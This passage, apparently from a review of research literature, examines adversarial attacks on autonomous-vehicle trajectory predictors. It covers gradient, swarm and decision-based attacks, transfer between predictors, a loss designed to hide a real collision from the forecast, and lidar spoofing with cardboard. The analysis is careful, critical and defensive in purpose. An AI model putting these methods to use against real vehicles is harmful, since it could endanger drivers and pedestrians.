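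4. Perturb the control inputs by projected gradient descent, for 30 steps, to increase the prediction error.

The loss for the last step has four terms:

$$L = l_{\text{obj}} + \alpha\, l_{\text{col}} + \beta\, l_{\text{bh}} + \gamma\, l_{\text{dyn}}$$

The first term rewards prediction error. The others penalise closeness to other road users, distance from the recorded path, and motion outside the vehicle's limits. The control inputs also have hard limits, but the 1 m tolerance around the recorded path is enforced only by a penalty, so a path can deviate by more than 1 m if this increases the prediction error enough.

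Cao and colleagues compared their attack with the older one by Zhang and colleagues on all 150 nuScenes validation scenes. They also ran a corrected version of the older attack, with limits taken from real vehicles and a direct limit on curvature, which depends on the angle of the steering wheel. The table gives the ADE in metres and the share of the older attack's paths that broke the curvature limit.

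| Predictor | No attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack | Same attack, corrected limits | AdvDO | Paths over the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 3.39 | 10% |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 3.81 | 9% |
| Trajectron++, with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 3.20 | 12% |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 3.58 | 14% |

With the corrected limits, the older attack raised the error by at most about 3%. AdvDO raised it by 70% to 85% with vehicle limits from the same source, so drivable attacks can still be harmful. The difference is probably due to how the two methods search. The older method shrinks the whole perturbation whenever one point breaks a limit, which happens more often with tighter limits. AdvDO changes the control inputs directly, so it can build up a smooth deviation over several steps.

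Some of the added error would not matter to the ego vehicle. When Cao and colleagues weighted each error by its influence on the ego vehicle's plan, the attack raised the weighted ADE by 40% to 53%, less than it raised the unweighted ADE. They then tested the attack against two planners in simulation, where it caused collisions.

The attack worked best on fairly straight paths. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because a car has more freedom to vary its path on a straight road than in a bend. Miss rates were also higher in faster traffic, where the same misjudgement puts the forecast further from the true position.

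The evidence that AdvDO's paths look natural is weaker than the evidence that they are drivable. Five people with driving licences looked at 50 of the paths drawn on a map and judged an average of 2.2 to break traffic rules. They did not rate unaltered paths or the older attack's paths for comparison, and a path can obey every rule and still look odd. The estimated disturbance to the plans of road users within 5 m was 2.33 for Zhang and colleagues' attack and 1.34 for AdvDO, so AdvDO's paths still change the car's apparent behaviour, but by less.

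### Paths that resemble careful driving

In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that the earlier methods' fixed limits do not suit both slow and fast traffic. They also objected that a path built from perturbed control inputs gradually drifts from the original, so it no longer joins the car's recorded future.

Their attack begins with a search limited only by the 1 m perturbation bound, from 20 random starting points. The result need not be drivable. They attach it to real recorded positions at both ends, including the first position of the recorded future, and then simulate a car that tries to follow it. The simulated car steers towards a point further along the path, a standard technique known as pure pursuit. If that point is a distance *L* ahead and *s* to the side, the car aims for a curvature of

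$$\kappa = \frac{2s}{L^2}$$

The car advances 0.2 m at a time, and the curvature of its path can change only gradually, as it does when a driver turns the steering wheel.

The distance *L* is how far the car travels in two seconds at its average speed. Substituting *L* = 2*v* into the formula for sideways acceleration gives *v*²κ = *s*/2. The method adapts to speed because *v* cancels out, so a target point 1 m to the side requires a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at low and high speeds alike.

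On average, the attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% across five combinations of predictor and dataset. For Trajectron++ without a map on nuScenes, ADE rose from 3.84 m to 7.31 m. No path needed an acceleration above 1.8 m/s². In Zhang and colleagues' attack, about 10% of paths exceeded 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues take as the usual limit of an ordinary car. This share is close to the 9% to 14% that Cao and colleagues found with a different criterion. Perhaps a tenth of the older attack's paths are therefore undrivable at 2 Hz.

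The prediction errors may still overstate the deception. Yin and colleagues rebuild each path from the scene's average speed and sample it at equal intervals, which seems to give the car a nearly constant speed even if the recorded car was braking. If the input shows no braking, the predictor will forecast none, and its forecast will miss the recorded future because the braking was removed. The 1 m bound also applies to the search and not to the rebuilt path, so the rebuilt path can stray further from the recording. For example, if a car brakes steadily from 10 m/s to a stop in two seconds, a car that covers the same distance in the same time at constant speed is 2.5 m behind it after one second.

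*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024), by Yingkai Dong and colleagues, argues that earlier adversarial trajectories differ so much from human driving that an anomaly detector could easily flag them. Its attack describes motion in Frenet coordinates, which separate distance along a path from distance to the side of it, so a bend can be treated much like a straight road. The attack also replaces some hard limits with weighted penalties, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation. In tests on two predictors and two datasets, it succeeded more than 87% of the time and beat every earlier attack in the comparison. In a production-grade simulator, its paths made automated vehicles brake hard. This success rate of 87% cannot be compared with Yin and colleagues' results, which are errors in metres.

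### When the recorded future is out of reach

All these studies compare the forecast with the future recorded in the dataset. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object that a car with an altered past may no longer be able to reach that future. Their example is a driver who intends to turn left but wants to look like someone going straight on. The altered approach may leave the car in a position or at a speed that makes the turn impossible. The car will then go straight on, as the predictor forecast, yet the experiment measures a large error.

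The effect can be large even when the alteration is small and drivable. If a car accelerates by an extra 1.4 m/s² for the 1.1 seconds of history that the predictor sees, it ends up 0.85 m ahead of the recorded car and 1.5 m/s faster. If it then accelerates and brakes exactly as the recorded car did, its growing lead averages about 1.8 m over the next 1.2 seconds. A predictor that forecast this car's motion perfectly would therefore have an ADE of 1.8 m against the recorded trajectory.

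Schumann and colleagues therefore perturb the future as well as the past. As in AdvDO, they change control inputs and calculate the path from them. The acceleration may change by up to 2 m/s² and the curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. The total curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre, which corresponds to a turn of 5 m radius. The past positions must stay within 0.9 m of the recorded ones. The future path must also stay within 0.9 m of the recorded path, but the car may travel along it earlier or later. They enforce these limits by adding the term −ln(0.9 − *d*) to the loss, where *d* is the deviation in metres. This term grows without limit as *d* approaches 0.9, so the search never crosses the boundary if its steps are small enough.

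They tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns across the path of an oncoming automated vehicle, driven by 16 people in a simulator. The positions came at 10 Hz, with 12 past points and a forecast of 1.2 seconds. The prediction was made as late as possible, when the oncoming vehicle could barely still stop before the junction. These are the results when the attack maximises ADE:

| Attack | ADE (m) | Largest shift of a past position (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average curvature (1/m) |
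|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | none | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Positions, distance bound only | 4.045 | 0.77 | 53.4 | 20.9 |
| Positions, Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 | 0.71 | 49.4 | 20.1 |
| Control inputs, past only | 1.030 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.006 |
| Control inputs, past and future | 0.250 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

Both attacks on positions require an average acceleration of about five times that of gravity and turns with a radius of 5 cm. These values result from the sampling rate. At 10 Hz, a car that alternates between 13 cm ahead of its recorded position and 13 cm behind it already needs 52 m/s². At 2 Hz, the same alternation would need only 2.1 m/s² and pass most checks.

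The attack on past control inputs is drivable, but its ADE of 1.030 m does not prove that the predictor made a mistake, because even a perfect forecast could have an ADE of 1.8 m in the example above. When the attack must also keep the future reachable, the ADE falls to 0.250 m, about twice the clean error.

That figure probably understates the worst case. When Schumann and colleagues maximised the final error instead, under the same limits, the ADE reached 0.581 m, more than twice the value they found by maximising the ADE directly. They explain that the last forecast point usually has the largest error, so maximising that error alone drives the search more strongly. A better search might find an even larger ADE.

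The 0.250 m figure may also overstate the predictor's mistakes. Schumann and colleagues still compare the forecast with the recorded future, and their limit lets the car run slightly ahead of or behind that recording. Part of the error may again be a correct forecast of a car with slightly different timing.

Cao and colleagues also ran a version of AdvDO that kept the car's current state fixed. They did so for a different purpose, but this version largely avoids the objection, because a car in its recorded state can drive its recorded future. It raised ADE by 15% to 32%, depending on the predictor, compared with 70% to 85% for the full attack. Much of the full attack's effect may therefore come from cars that were no longer heading for the recorded future used to score the forecast. Fixing the current state doesn't work for an attack on several forecasts in a row, because each position becomes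 the current one in turn.

### Collisions that the forecast misses

Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack that produces a false negative collision. The adversarial vehicle drives into the ego vehicle's path while the forecast shows it passing safely. The attack minimises

$$L = \min_t \lVert \tilde{y}_t - e_t \rVert + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \tilde{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the adversarial vehicle's altered future, *e* the ego vehicle's recorded future, and $\tilde{p}$ and *p* the average forecasts with and without the attack. The first term brings the two vehicles together. The second keeps the forecast as it would have been without an attack, so that nothing alerts the planner.

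When the attack used control inputs, 72% of the altered paths hit the ego vehicle. Only 1.8% of the forecasts showed a collision, close to the 1.5% without an attack. The average displacement error (ADE) against the recorded future was 0.123 m, almost the same as the unattacked error. Because the forecast covers only 1.2 seconds, the ego vehicle would have had almost no time to react.

For these attacks, Schumann and colleagues did not require the car to stay close to its recorded future, since it has to leave that future to cause a crash. On average, the attacks moved its past positions by at most 7 cm. Nearly all of the danger therefore comes from what the driver does after the forecast, which no predictor can foresee if the car's earlier motion shows no sign of it. A driver who approaches normally and then changes speed by 2 m/s² for 1.2 seconds ends up 1.4 m from where they would have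 been, which can turn a near miss into a collision when two paths cross.

A useful comparison would leave the past untouched, alter only the future, and count the collisions. Schumann and colleagues don't report one, so we can't tell how much of the 72% comes from the predictor's weakness and how much from the attacker's freedom to swerve late. The result still shows that a planner needs some margin for a car that departs from its forecast at the last moment, however accurate the predictor is. The ego vehicle in this test also followed its recorded path and did not try to avoid the crash.

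The 2025 experiment covers only one predictor, one manoeuvre and one simulator dataset. The dataset includes several collisions between simulated vehicles, with extreme accelerations and curvatures. Zhang and colleagues' method derives its limits from the data, so the collisions loosened those limits, as Schumann and colleagues acknowledge. The older attack would therefore probably need less extreme motion on ordinary traffic data. However, the calculation for 10 Hz sampling does not depend on the dataset, and any attack that moves positions independently will have the same problem.

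### The same method on other predictors

In later tests of the method, drivable attacks with a constrained future were sometimes stronger than they were on the simulated left turns. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three newer predictors, ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer, in *STEP*, a benchmarking framework. They used the rounD roundabout recordings, with positions at 4 Hz and six-second forecasts, and counted only the best of six forecast paths.

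With a bound of 1 m, ADAPT's error rose by 34%, from 1.735 m to 2.319 m. AutoBot's rose from 1.646 m to 14.494 m, and Wayformer's also increased several times over. The size of the bound hardly mattered for AutoBot, whose error was still 14.477 m with a bound of 0.25 m.

Such a flat result is suspicious, because four times as much freedom should give an attacker some advantage. AutoBot's error was also within 2 cm of the same value when the attack was computed on either of the other two predictors. One possible explanation is that AutoBot fails on any path rebuilt from control inputs, perturbed or not. *STEP* notes that the rebuilding smooths the paths and suggests that this may even help ADAPT. Measuring the error on rebuilt paths with no perturbation would settle the question, but *STEP* does not report this test.

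The 2026 study of randomized smoothing by Schumann and colleagues used the same attack and shows a similar pattern on rounD. Quadrupling the bound from 0.25 m to 1 m raised the ADE of Trajectron++ under attack only from 4.989 m to 6.335 m on rounD, but roughly tripled it on the simulated left turns, from 0.663 m to 2.057 m. The error on the left turns grows gradually, as one would expect when an attack has more freedom. On rounD, most of the damage already occurs at the smallest bound, so the same doubt about the rebuilt paths applies, though less strongly than for AutoBot.

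### Following the path precisely enough

A path within a car's physical limits can still be hard to use in an attack, because the attacking car has to follow it closely and the ego vehicle has to measure it accurately. Cao and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Schumann and colleagues all used calculations to judge whether their paths were drivable, and none of them tested the paths with a real car on a road.

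Precision matters most for the attacks with the most realistic constraints. In Schumann and colleagues' 2025 attack on ADE with a constrained future, the past positions shifted by 5 cm on average and by 15 cm at most in a typical scene. Both shifts are smaller than the 22 to 24 cm that Salzmann and colleagues allowed for the effect of detection and tracking. If the ego vehicle's position measurements are off by a similar amount, the errors could mask the attack.

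Some evidence suggests that attacks can survive measurement errors. When Tan and colleagues added about 10 cm of noise in their 2022 study, the manipulated forecasts stayed near the attacker's targets, but the attacker could move each position by up to a metre. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* also reports that its attack is robust to noise from the components that feed the predictor. Schumann and colleagues passed the altered positions straight to the predictor, so it remains unknown whether shifts of a few centimetres would still have an effect after a real tracker processed them.

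## What can an attacker do with queries alone, or with no access at all?

Few attackers would have the parameters of a commercial predictor, so most could not compute the gradients that the attacks above require. They would have to query the predictor or use a different model instead.

### Searching with a swarm

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues paired their gradient attack with a score-based black-box attack, because some predictors contain steps that have no gradient. Such steps stop a gradient attack even when the attacker has all the code. The black-box attack uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method from 1995 that repeatedly moves a group of candidate solutions, called particles, using the best solutions the group has found so far.

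Here each particle is a list of shifts Δ for the car's past positions. It also has a velocity *v*, and it remembers *b*, the best list it has tried so far. The whole swarm remembers *g*, the best list that any particle has tried. In the standard form of the method, each round updates every particle as follows:

$$v \leftarrow w\,v + c_1 r_1\,(b - \Delta) + c_2 r_2\,(g - \Delta), \qquad \Delta \leftarrow \Delta + v$$

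$r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, so each particle keeps some of its old direction and moves a random amount towards each of the two remembered points. Zhang and colleagues used 10 particles and up to 100 rounds, with *w* = 1 and the other two coefficients set to 0.5 and 0.3. With *w* = 1 nothing slows the particles down, so they keep exploring, and the attack uses the best list found during the run. The objective and physical limits are the same as in the gradient attack. A full run takes about 1,000 forecasts.

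On Apolloscape, the swarm attack raised all six error measures almost as much as the gradient attack did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small, tightly limited search space. Each position can move in only two dimensions, by at most a metre, and many of those moves break a limit on speed or acceleration. The gradient attack shifted positions less overall, because the gradient steers it away from changes that don't add to the error.

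Counting the queries supports their explanation. Six past positions have 12 coordinates. An attacker who can read the forecasts can estimate the gradient by running the predictor once on the current path and once more after slightly nudging each coordinate in turn. That takes 13 forecasts per step, or 1,300 for 100 steps, which is close to the number the swarm uses. For a camera frame with over four million values, the same method would need more than four million queries per step. Against the straight-line predictor, three forecasts are enough. Moving the newest point 10 cm to the left raises the average leftward error by 45 cm, and moving the point before it 10 cm to the left lowers the error by 35 cm. These changes give the attacker both coefficients, from which the best attack can be calculated by hand.

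The swarm attack may not come as close to matching the gradient attack when histories are longer. To spoil six forecasts in a row on Apolloscape, the attacker has to choose 11 positions, and testing each candidate takes six forecasts instead of one. Argoverse 2, a newer dataset, has 50 past positions per car, or 100 coordinates. The gradient attack in this comparison is also fairly weak. AdvDO later did far more damage than it did under realistic vehicle limits, and nobody has compared a swarm attack with AdvDO.

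Cao and colleagues called black-box optimisation "slow and unreliable" when discussing an earlier method for generating risky traffic scenes, and in 2025 Schumann and colleagues described particle swarm optimisation in the same words. Neither group ran its own test. The 2022 results suggest the criticism is too harsh when the search covers a dozen tightly bounded coordinates.

### An attack that needs only yes or no

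*DTP-Attack*, a decision-based method that Li and colleagues published in March 2026, searches for the smallest change in positions that produces a chosen error, whereas the swarm searches for the largest error within a fixed limit on how far the positions may move. DTP-Attack closely resembles the Boundary Attack, which Yan and Yin list among the decision-based attacks on image classifiers.

The attacker first picks an aim and a threshold. To fake a manoeuvre, the average deviation in the chosen direction has to exceed 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthwise. To spoil accuracy, the ADE has to exceed 7.5 m on nuScenes or 3.5 m on Apolloscape, with higher thresholds for the FDE. Each query then returns yes if the forecast passes the threshold and no if it does not. The search goes like this:

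1. Draw random paths around the recorded one until one of them gets a yes. This path may be far from the original.
2. Move it towards the recorded path, to get close to the boundary between yes and no.
3. Take a random sideways step, at right angles to the line that leads back to the recorded path. If the answer is no, shrink the step by 5% and try again.
4. Take a step inwards, towards the recorded path. If the answer is no, shrink the step by 10% and try again.
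5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the inward step has shrunk to almost nothing, the path stops improving, or 1,000 rounds have passed.

The search needs sideways steps because moving inwards alone soon gets stuck. Take the straight-line predictor again, with a threshold of 2 m for the average leftward error. That error is 4.5 times the shift of the newest point minus 3.5 times the shift of the point before it. Suppose the first successful path shifts the newest point 1 m to the left and leaves the other point unmoved. The error is then 4.5 m, so the search can move inwards until the newest point is only about 0.44 m to the left. A smaller shift would bring the error below 2 m and change the answer to no.

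Suppose a sideways step then moves the earlier point 0.2 m to the right. The error rises to 2.7 m. The attacker doesn't see that number, but the answer is still yes, and there is room to move inwards again. The search can shrink both shifts by about a quarter, to 0.33 m left and 0.15 m right. The total shift, measured as the root of the sum of squares, falls from 0.44 m to 0.36 m. The smallest possible value is 0.35 m, so one round has achieved nearly all of the possible reduction.

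Li and colleagues show a similar pattern for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. In one run, the measured distance from the recorded path fell from 9.48 m to 4.74 m after one query, 1.20 m after 24 and 0.29 m after 2,007. Most of the improvement usually came within 300 queries.

They tested 100 scenes for each of five combinations of predictor and dataset:

| Predictor | Dataset | Faked manoeuvres that succeeded | Clean ADE (m) | ADE under attack (m) | Size of the shift (m) |
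|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 | 8.27 | 0.21 |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 | 4.68 | 0.29 |
| Trajectron++, no map | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 | 8.15 | 0.12 |
| Trajectron++, no map | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 | 4.23 | 0.36 |
| Trajectron++, with map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 | 4.05 | 0.45 |

The attack faked a manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of attempts and multiplied the ADE by between 1.9 and 4.2. It succeeded about half as often against the model with a map as against the others, and it needed larger shifts. The shift sizes come from the accuracy tests. Li and colleagues label them as mean squared errors but give them in metres. They are probably ordinary distances, because the first inward step in the run above exactly halved the value, and a move halfway back would cut a squared distance to a quarter.

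### What these success rates measure

The error multipliers depend heavily on the thresholds. On Apolloscape, Trajectron++ has a clean ADE of 1.00 m, so any search that passes the 3.5 m threshold has multiplied the error by at least 3.5. On nuScenes, GRIP++ has a clean ADE of 4.34 m, so passing the 7.5 m threshold takes a factor of only 1.7. The search then moves back towards the recorded path and stops just beyond the threshold, so a higher threshold would have given a larger multiplier but required larger shifts. Because the search always stops there, one would expect the results to have a narrow spread, which Li and colleagues present as a sign that an attacker can control the outcome precisely.

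Trajectron++ with a map is the exception. Its average ADE under attack, 4.05 m, is far below the 7.5 m threshold, so many of the searches must have failed. If the failed scenes kept their clean error of about 2 m and the successful ones ended just above 7.5 m, a success rate of about 37% would give this average. The same calculation for the FDE gives 40%. Both estimates are close to the 41% for faked manoeuvres.

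A bigger problem is that the paths DTP-Attack finds may not be drivable. Its search has no physical limits, on the assumption that a path close to a real one will also be realistic. But the smallest shift that fools the straight-line predictor moves the newest point 28 cm left and the previous one 22 cm right. A car can make that swerve if the points are sampled at 2 Hz, but at 10 Hz it would need a lateral acceleration of about 70 m/s².

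Li and colleagues check the finished paths with the vehicle model that Yin and colleagues developed for *SA-Attack*, and they count an attempt to fake a manoeuvre as a success only if its path passes. For every predictor, including the one with a map, the average deviations are just above the thresholds, between 2.01 m and 2.33 m sideways and between 3.01 m and 3.21 m lengthwise. So either the averages leave out the failures, or nearly all the searches fooled the predictor and the failures were paths that no car could drive. In the second case, the map would help mostly by forcing the attacker into larger and less drivable shifts. It is also unclear whether the ADE figures include undrivable paths.

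Li and colleagues report that DTP-Attack beat two earlier black-box methods on every measure. One was the particle swarm, and the other was Simple Black-box Attack, which comes from image classification. They ran DTP-Attack first and then confined the other two methods to the perturbation bounds it had found. This is fairer than it sounds, because those bounds contain at least one path that works and the other two methods could use the numerical errors. But Li and colleagues also say that score-based methods, unlike DTP-Attack, have to respect physical limits during the search as well.

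DTP-Attack may also have had twice its stated query budget. Each method was supposed to have 1,000 queries per scene, yet the illustrated run of DTP-Attack used 2,007. Each round takes at least two queries, one for each kind of step, so 1,000 rounds would take at least 2,000. The limit may therefore have applied to rounds instead of queries. The extra queries probably made little difference to the outcome, because the search makes most of its progress in the first 300. The published comparison shows only normalised scores on a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

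Li and colleagues are wrong in one of their arguments against score-based attacks, that these can only reduce accuracy and cannot fake a manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues had already used deviations in four directions as objectives for both their gradient attack and their score-based swarm attack, and DTP-Attack uses the same formula.

Outside a laboratory, the yes-or-no answer is the hardest part for an attacker to get, since the experiment computes it from the complete forecast and the car's true future path. An attacker with the complete forecast can measure the error directly and run a swarm search, so the method is useful only to one who has to rely on the ego vehicle's reactions, such as braking.

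Braking is a poor substitute for the laboratory answer, because it depends on the planner and the distance between the cars as well as the forecast, and the ego vehicle may brake for some other reason. For each query, the attacker would have to drive past the ego vehicle again with everyone else back in the same positions. At one minute per attempt, 300 queries would take five hours and 2,007 would take more than 33. Measurement errors would affect this method more than most, because it works at the boundary between success and failure, where an error of a few centimetres can change the answer. The published algorithm keeps refining the path until its inward step is smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Because the finished path lies so close to the boundary, it has almost no margin, and a driver who strays slightly from it may lose the effect. An attacker could allow for this by setting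 a higher threshold than they need. Li and colleagues tested thresholds of up to 6 m for faked manoeuvres and found that higher thresholds require larger shifts.

### Attacks computed on a different predictor

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their attack transfers between predictors. Using the Apolloscape dataset, they computed adversarial paths on each of their three predictors and fed them to the other two. The prediction error was higher than without an attack in 90% of cases. They concluded that the attack exploits patterns common to predictors in general.

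The 90% figure includes any increase, however small. To measure the size of the effect, Zhang and colleagues divided the target model's error by the error of the model used to compute the attack, then averaged this ratio over their six error measures to get a score. These scores are hard to interpret alone because predictors make errors even without an attack, and some are easier to mislead than others. For comparison, one can use the paper's published averages to estimate the scores of an attack that does nothing and of a white-box attack aimed directly at the target.

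| Computed on | Used against | Score if the attack did nothing | Reported score | Score of a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | FQA | 11% | 65% | 67% |
| GRIP++ | FQA | 11% | 61% | 75% |
| FQA | GRIP++ | 12% | 43% | 133% |
| Trajectron++ | GRIP++ | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| FQA | Trajectron++ | 8% | 17% | 155% |
| GRIP++ | Trajectron++ | 7% | 16% | 117% |

Paths computed on Trajectron++ did nearly as much damage to FQA's predictions as a direct attack. Paths computed on other models had less than a tenth of the effect of a direct attack when used against Trajectron++. The size of the effect depended much more on the target model than on the model used to compute the path. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ uses more features of the path, so an attack built on fewer features can't reproduce the full error. FQA's reliance on the last two positions would explain why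 attacks transfer to it so well, since a false sideways step at the end of the path misleads it whichever model the attacker used to find that step.

Cao and colleagues measured the transfer rate, which is the increase in error on the target model divided by the increase on the source model. This excludes the clean error. The rate was at least 77% between models with the same backbone (AgentFormer with and without a map, or Trajectron++ with and without a map). The 77% therefore applies to an attacker who knows the target's architecture and has similar training data, but lacks the exact parameters and perhaps the map. The attacks also transferred between the two architectures.

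In the largest recent test, attacks seem at first sight to transfer well between predictors. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues (2025) computed attacks on ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer and tried each one on all three and on a fourth predictor, FJMP. They could not attack FJMP directly because its data preparation blocks the gradient, but paths computed on the other models raised its error on the rounD roundabouts from 2.0 m to between 12.5 m and 12.7 m. They conclude that an attacker may not need access to a vehicle's own predictor, since tuning the attack on another model with similar training data might be enough.

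The details weaken that conclusion. FJMP's error barely changed with the model the attack came from or with the perturbation bound (0.25 m or 1 m). Wayformer's error was also about the same in every case, and with the 1 m bound, a path computed on ADAPT raised its error slightly more than one computed on Wayformer itself. A real attack should work best on the model it was made for. As may be the case with AutoBot, whose results were similarly flat, these predictors may fail on any path rebuilt from control inputs. That would still be a weakness, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether attacks transfer.

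ADAPT is the only one of the four models for which the measurement looks sound, because only its error clearly grew with the bound, as it should under a real attack. With a 1 m bound, an attack computed on ADAPT itself raised its error by 34%. Little of that effect transferred from other models. Attacks computed on AutoBot and Wayformer raised ADAPT's error by only 3% and 5% at the same bound, and often lowered it at smaller bounds.

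Training data seems to affect robustness too. A version of FJMP trained only on Argoverse 2, which consists mostly of American traffic, had a clean error of 5.8 m on the German roundabouts, and the attacks raised it by 12% to 18%. Schumann and colleagues attribute this robustness to the larger and more varied dataset. But they computed all the attacks on predictors trained on rounD, so the attacks may also have been weaker because FJMP was trained on different data.

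Two other studies report transfer in less detail. The attack by Bai and colleagues transferred well from VectorNet to TNT but much less well to Traj-LLM. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* describes its attack as transferable across predictors.

Attacks on end-to-end driving models, which go from camera images to a driving plan in a single network, also tend to transfer better between closely related models. *Off the Rails* (2026) computed one image perturbation on each of four such models and tested it on the other three. Transfer was close to zero between different architectures and partial within one family. *Beyond Crash* (2026) computed a printed patch on one variant of a model and tested it on two others with a different internal size and different output layers. The patch scored 100% on one measure of success and about as well as an attack with full knowledge of the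 model on the other. Transfer can still be weak between related models, as *UniAda* (2026) found with perturbations computed on CILRS and tested on CILR.

These models take in millions of pixel values, while a trajectory predictor takes in a few dozen coordinates, so the comparison is only rough. With so few inputs, predictors have fewer ways to be wrong, and two of them are more likely to share a mistake. FQA seems to be an example, but Trajectron++ and ADAPT show that an attacker can't rely on shared mistakes.

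### Where the queries could come from

Yan and Yin describe black-box attacks as a threat to online machine-learning services, which keep the model secret but return its output to anyone who sends an input. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to driving by assuming that the attacker can call the programming interface of the victim's predictor, but a car on the road does not offer strangers such an interface.

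The easiest way round this is to attack open-source driving software. Zhang and colleagues reproduced their attack on Baidu Apollo 6.0, whose predictor reads two seconds of history at 10 Hz, and made it forecast a false lane change in a simulator. Bai and colleagues used Autoware, also open-source, in their test vehicle, but they had installed the TNT predictor themselves. An attacker who has the software usually has the parameters too and can use gradients, so they need queries only where the code blocks the gradient, as it does in FJMP. *STEP* did not test a particle swarm attack on FJMP directly, which could have shown how much of FJMP's failure was due to the attack.

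An attacker could also buy the same type of car as the victim's. If they managed to extract the software and feed it positions directly, they could run thousands of queries in private without driving. Otherwise, they could only watch the car brake on a test track. The victim's car may have received a firmware update that changed the model, but results in *Beyond Crash* suggest that an attack can still work after such a change if the new version is close to the old one, at least for a camera-based model.

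The last option is to plan the attack on a substitute model, which Schumann and colleagues mention for cases where a company withholds gradients to protect its intellectual property. A substitute works best when the target's design is predictable. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) makes this point about trackers, the stage before the predictor. Most trackers first detect objects and then link the detections using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's motion, so an attacker can plan on one tracker and use the result against another. Predictors have less in common. They differ in architecture and in their use of maps, and Zhang and colleagues note that the length and sampling rate of the history they read also vary from one driving system to another.

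An attacker with no access would therefore have to guess most of these choices correctly, and could check the guesses only by trying the attack on the road. Zhang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Schumann and colleagues all measured transfer between research models that they could run themselves, and they fed the same positions to the source and target models. None of them tested a path computed on a substitute model against a commercial vehicle with an unknown predictor.

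## Can forecasts be corrupted through objects, maps or training data?

An attacker who drives the adversarial vehicle has to follow a computed path to within centimetres, next to a vehicle whose speed and reactions are hard to predict. The attacker can instead corrupt a forecast by placing objects beside a parked car so that the ego vehicle measures the car's position wrongly, altering the map that the predictor uses, or tampering with its training data.

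### A parked car that seems to pull out

Laser reflections from an object placed next to a car can slightly shift the box that perception software draws around the car, or point it in the wrong direction. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to mislead a predictor. In the paper's scenario, the adversarial vehicle is parked at the roadside with a few pieces of cardboard around it, and the ego vehicle approaches in the adjacent lane. The predictor forecasts that the parked car will pull out, and the planner brakes, accelerates or changes lane to avoid it.

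With the straight-line predictor, a small error in the box can make a parked car appear to pull out if the error changes between measurements. If every measurement put the car 0.5 m too close to the road, the car would still appear to stand still, and the forecast would be off by only 0.5 m. If only the latest measurement were off by 0.5 m, with two measurements per second, the car would appear to move sideways at 1 m/s, and the forecast for three seconds ahead would be 3.5 m from where the car is standing.

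Lou and colleagues tested which of the five past states matters most to real predictors by altering one at a time and adding random noise to the others. They measured the average distance between the parked car's forecast path and the ego vehicle's planned path. For AgentFormer, the distance was 6.3 m without an attack, 5.9 m with the oldest state altered and 3.9 m with the latest state altered. For Trajectron++, altering the latest state reduced the distance from 6.3 m to 2.7 m.

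They attribute the result to how the two models process their input. Trajectron++ takes the states in order and relies heavily on the last one. AgentFormer converts all positions to coordinates centred on the latest position, so an error there shifts the whole history. Cao and colleagues had found the same pattern for moving cars, where their attack was much weaker if it could not alter the current state.

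Lou and colleagues therefore designed the attack around a single point on the road. The lidar's measurements from that point don't depend on how fast the ego vehicle got there, but its older measurements do.

The planning works backwards from the forecast, in two stages. The first stage looks for a change δ to the parked car's latest state (its two coordinates and its heading) that brings the forecast as close as possible to the ego vehicle's planned path:

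$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\lVert \tilde{Y}^{v} - P^{v}\rVert_2 + \lVert \delta - \delta^{\text{box}}\rVert_1\Big]$$

Here $\tilde{Y}^{v}$ is the forecast, $P^{v}$ is the planned path, and the average runs over a range of ego-vehicle speeds *v*. Because objects can change a box only in limited ways, the second term keeps δ close to $\delta^{\text{box}}$, the change nearest to δ among those that objects produced in a set of sample placements. In 100 nuScenes scenes and one of the researchers' own, most of these placements moved the box by less than 1 m in each coordinate. The changes in heading formed separate clusters, and in some clusters the detector had mistaken the front of the car for the back.

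The second stage picks the sample placement whose effect is most similar to the desired change and refines it by trying small variations.

This attack assumes a great deal of knowledge. The attacker has the ego vehicle's detector, tracker and predictor, perhaps from taking apart an identical car, and records the site in advance from a lidar-equipped car. They do not need access to the ego vehicle's live data.

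### What the 63% counts

On 100 nuScenes scenes, the attack reached a "collision rate" of up to 63%. The term is misleading because it counts false positives rather than crashes. It is the share of forecasts in which the parked car's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's planned path at some future moment. Any real danger comes from the manoeuvre the ego vehicle makes to avoid the predicted collision.

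Reaching 63% also took up to 2,000 queries to the driving software per attack. The two-stage search did better with 400 queries than a search that tried random placements and kept the best did with 2,000.

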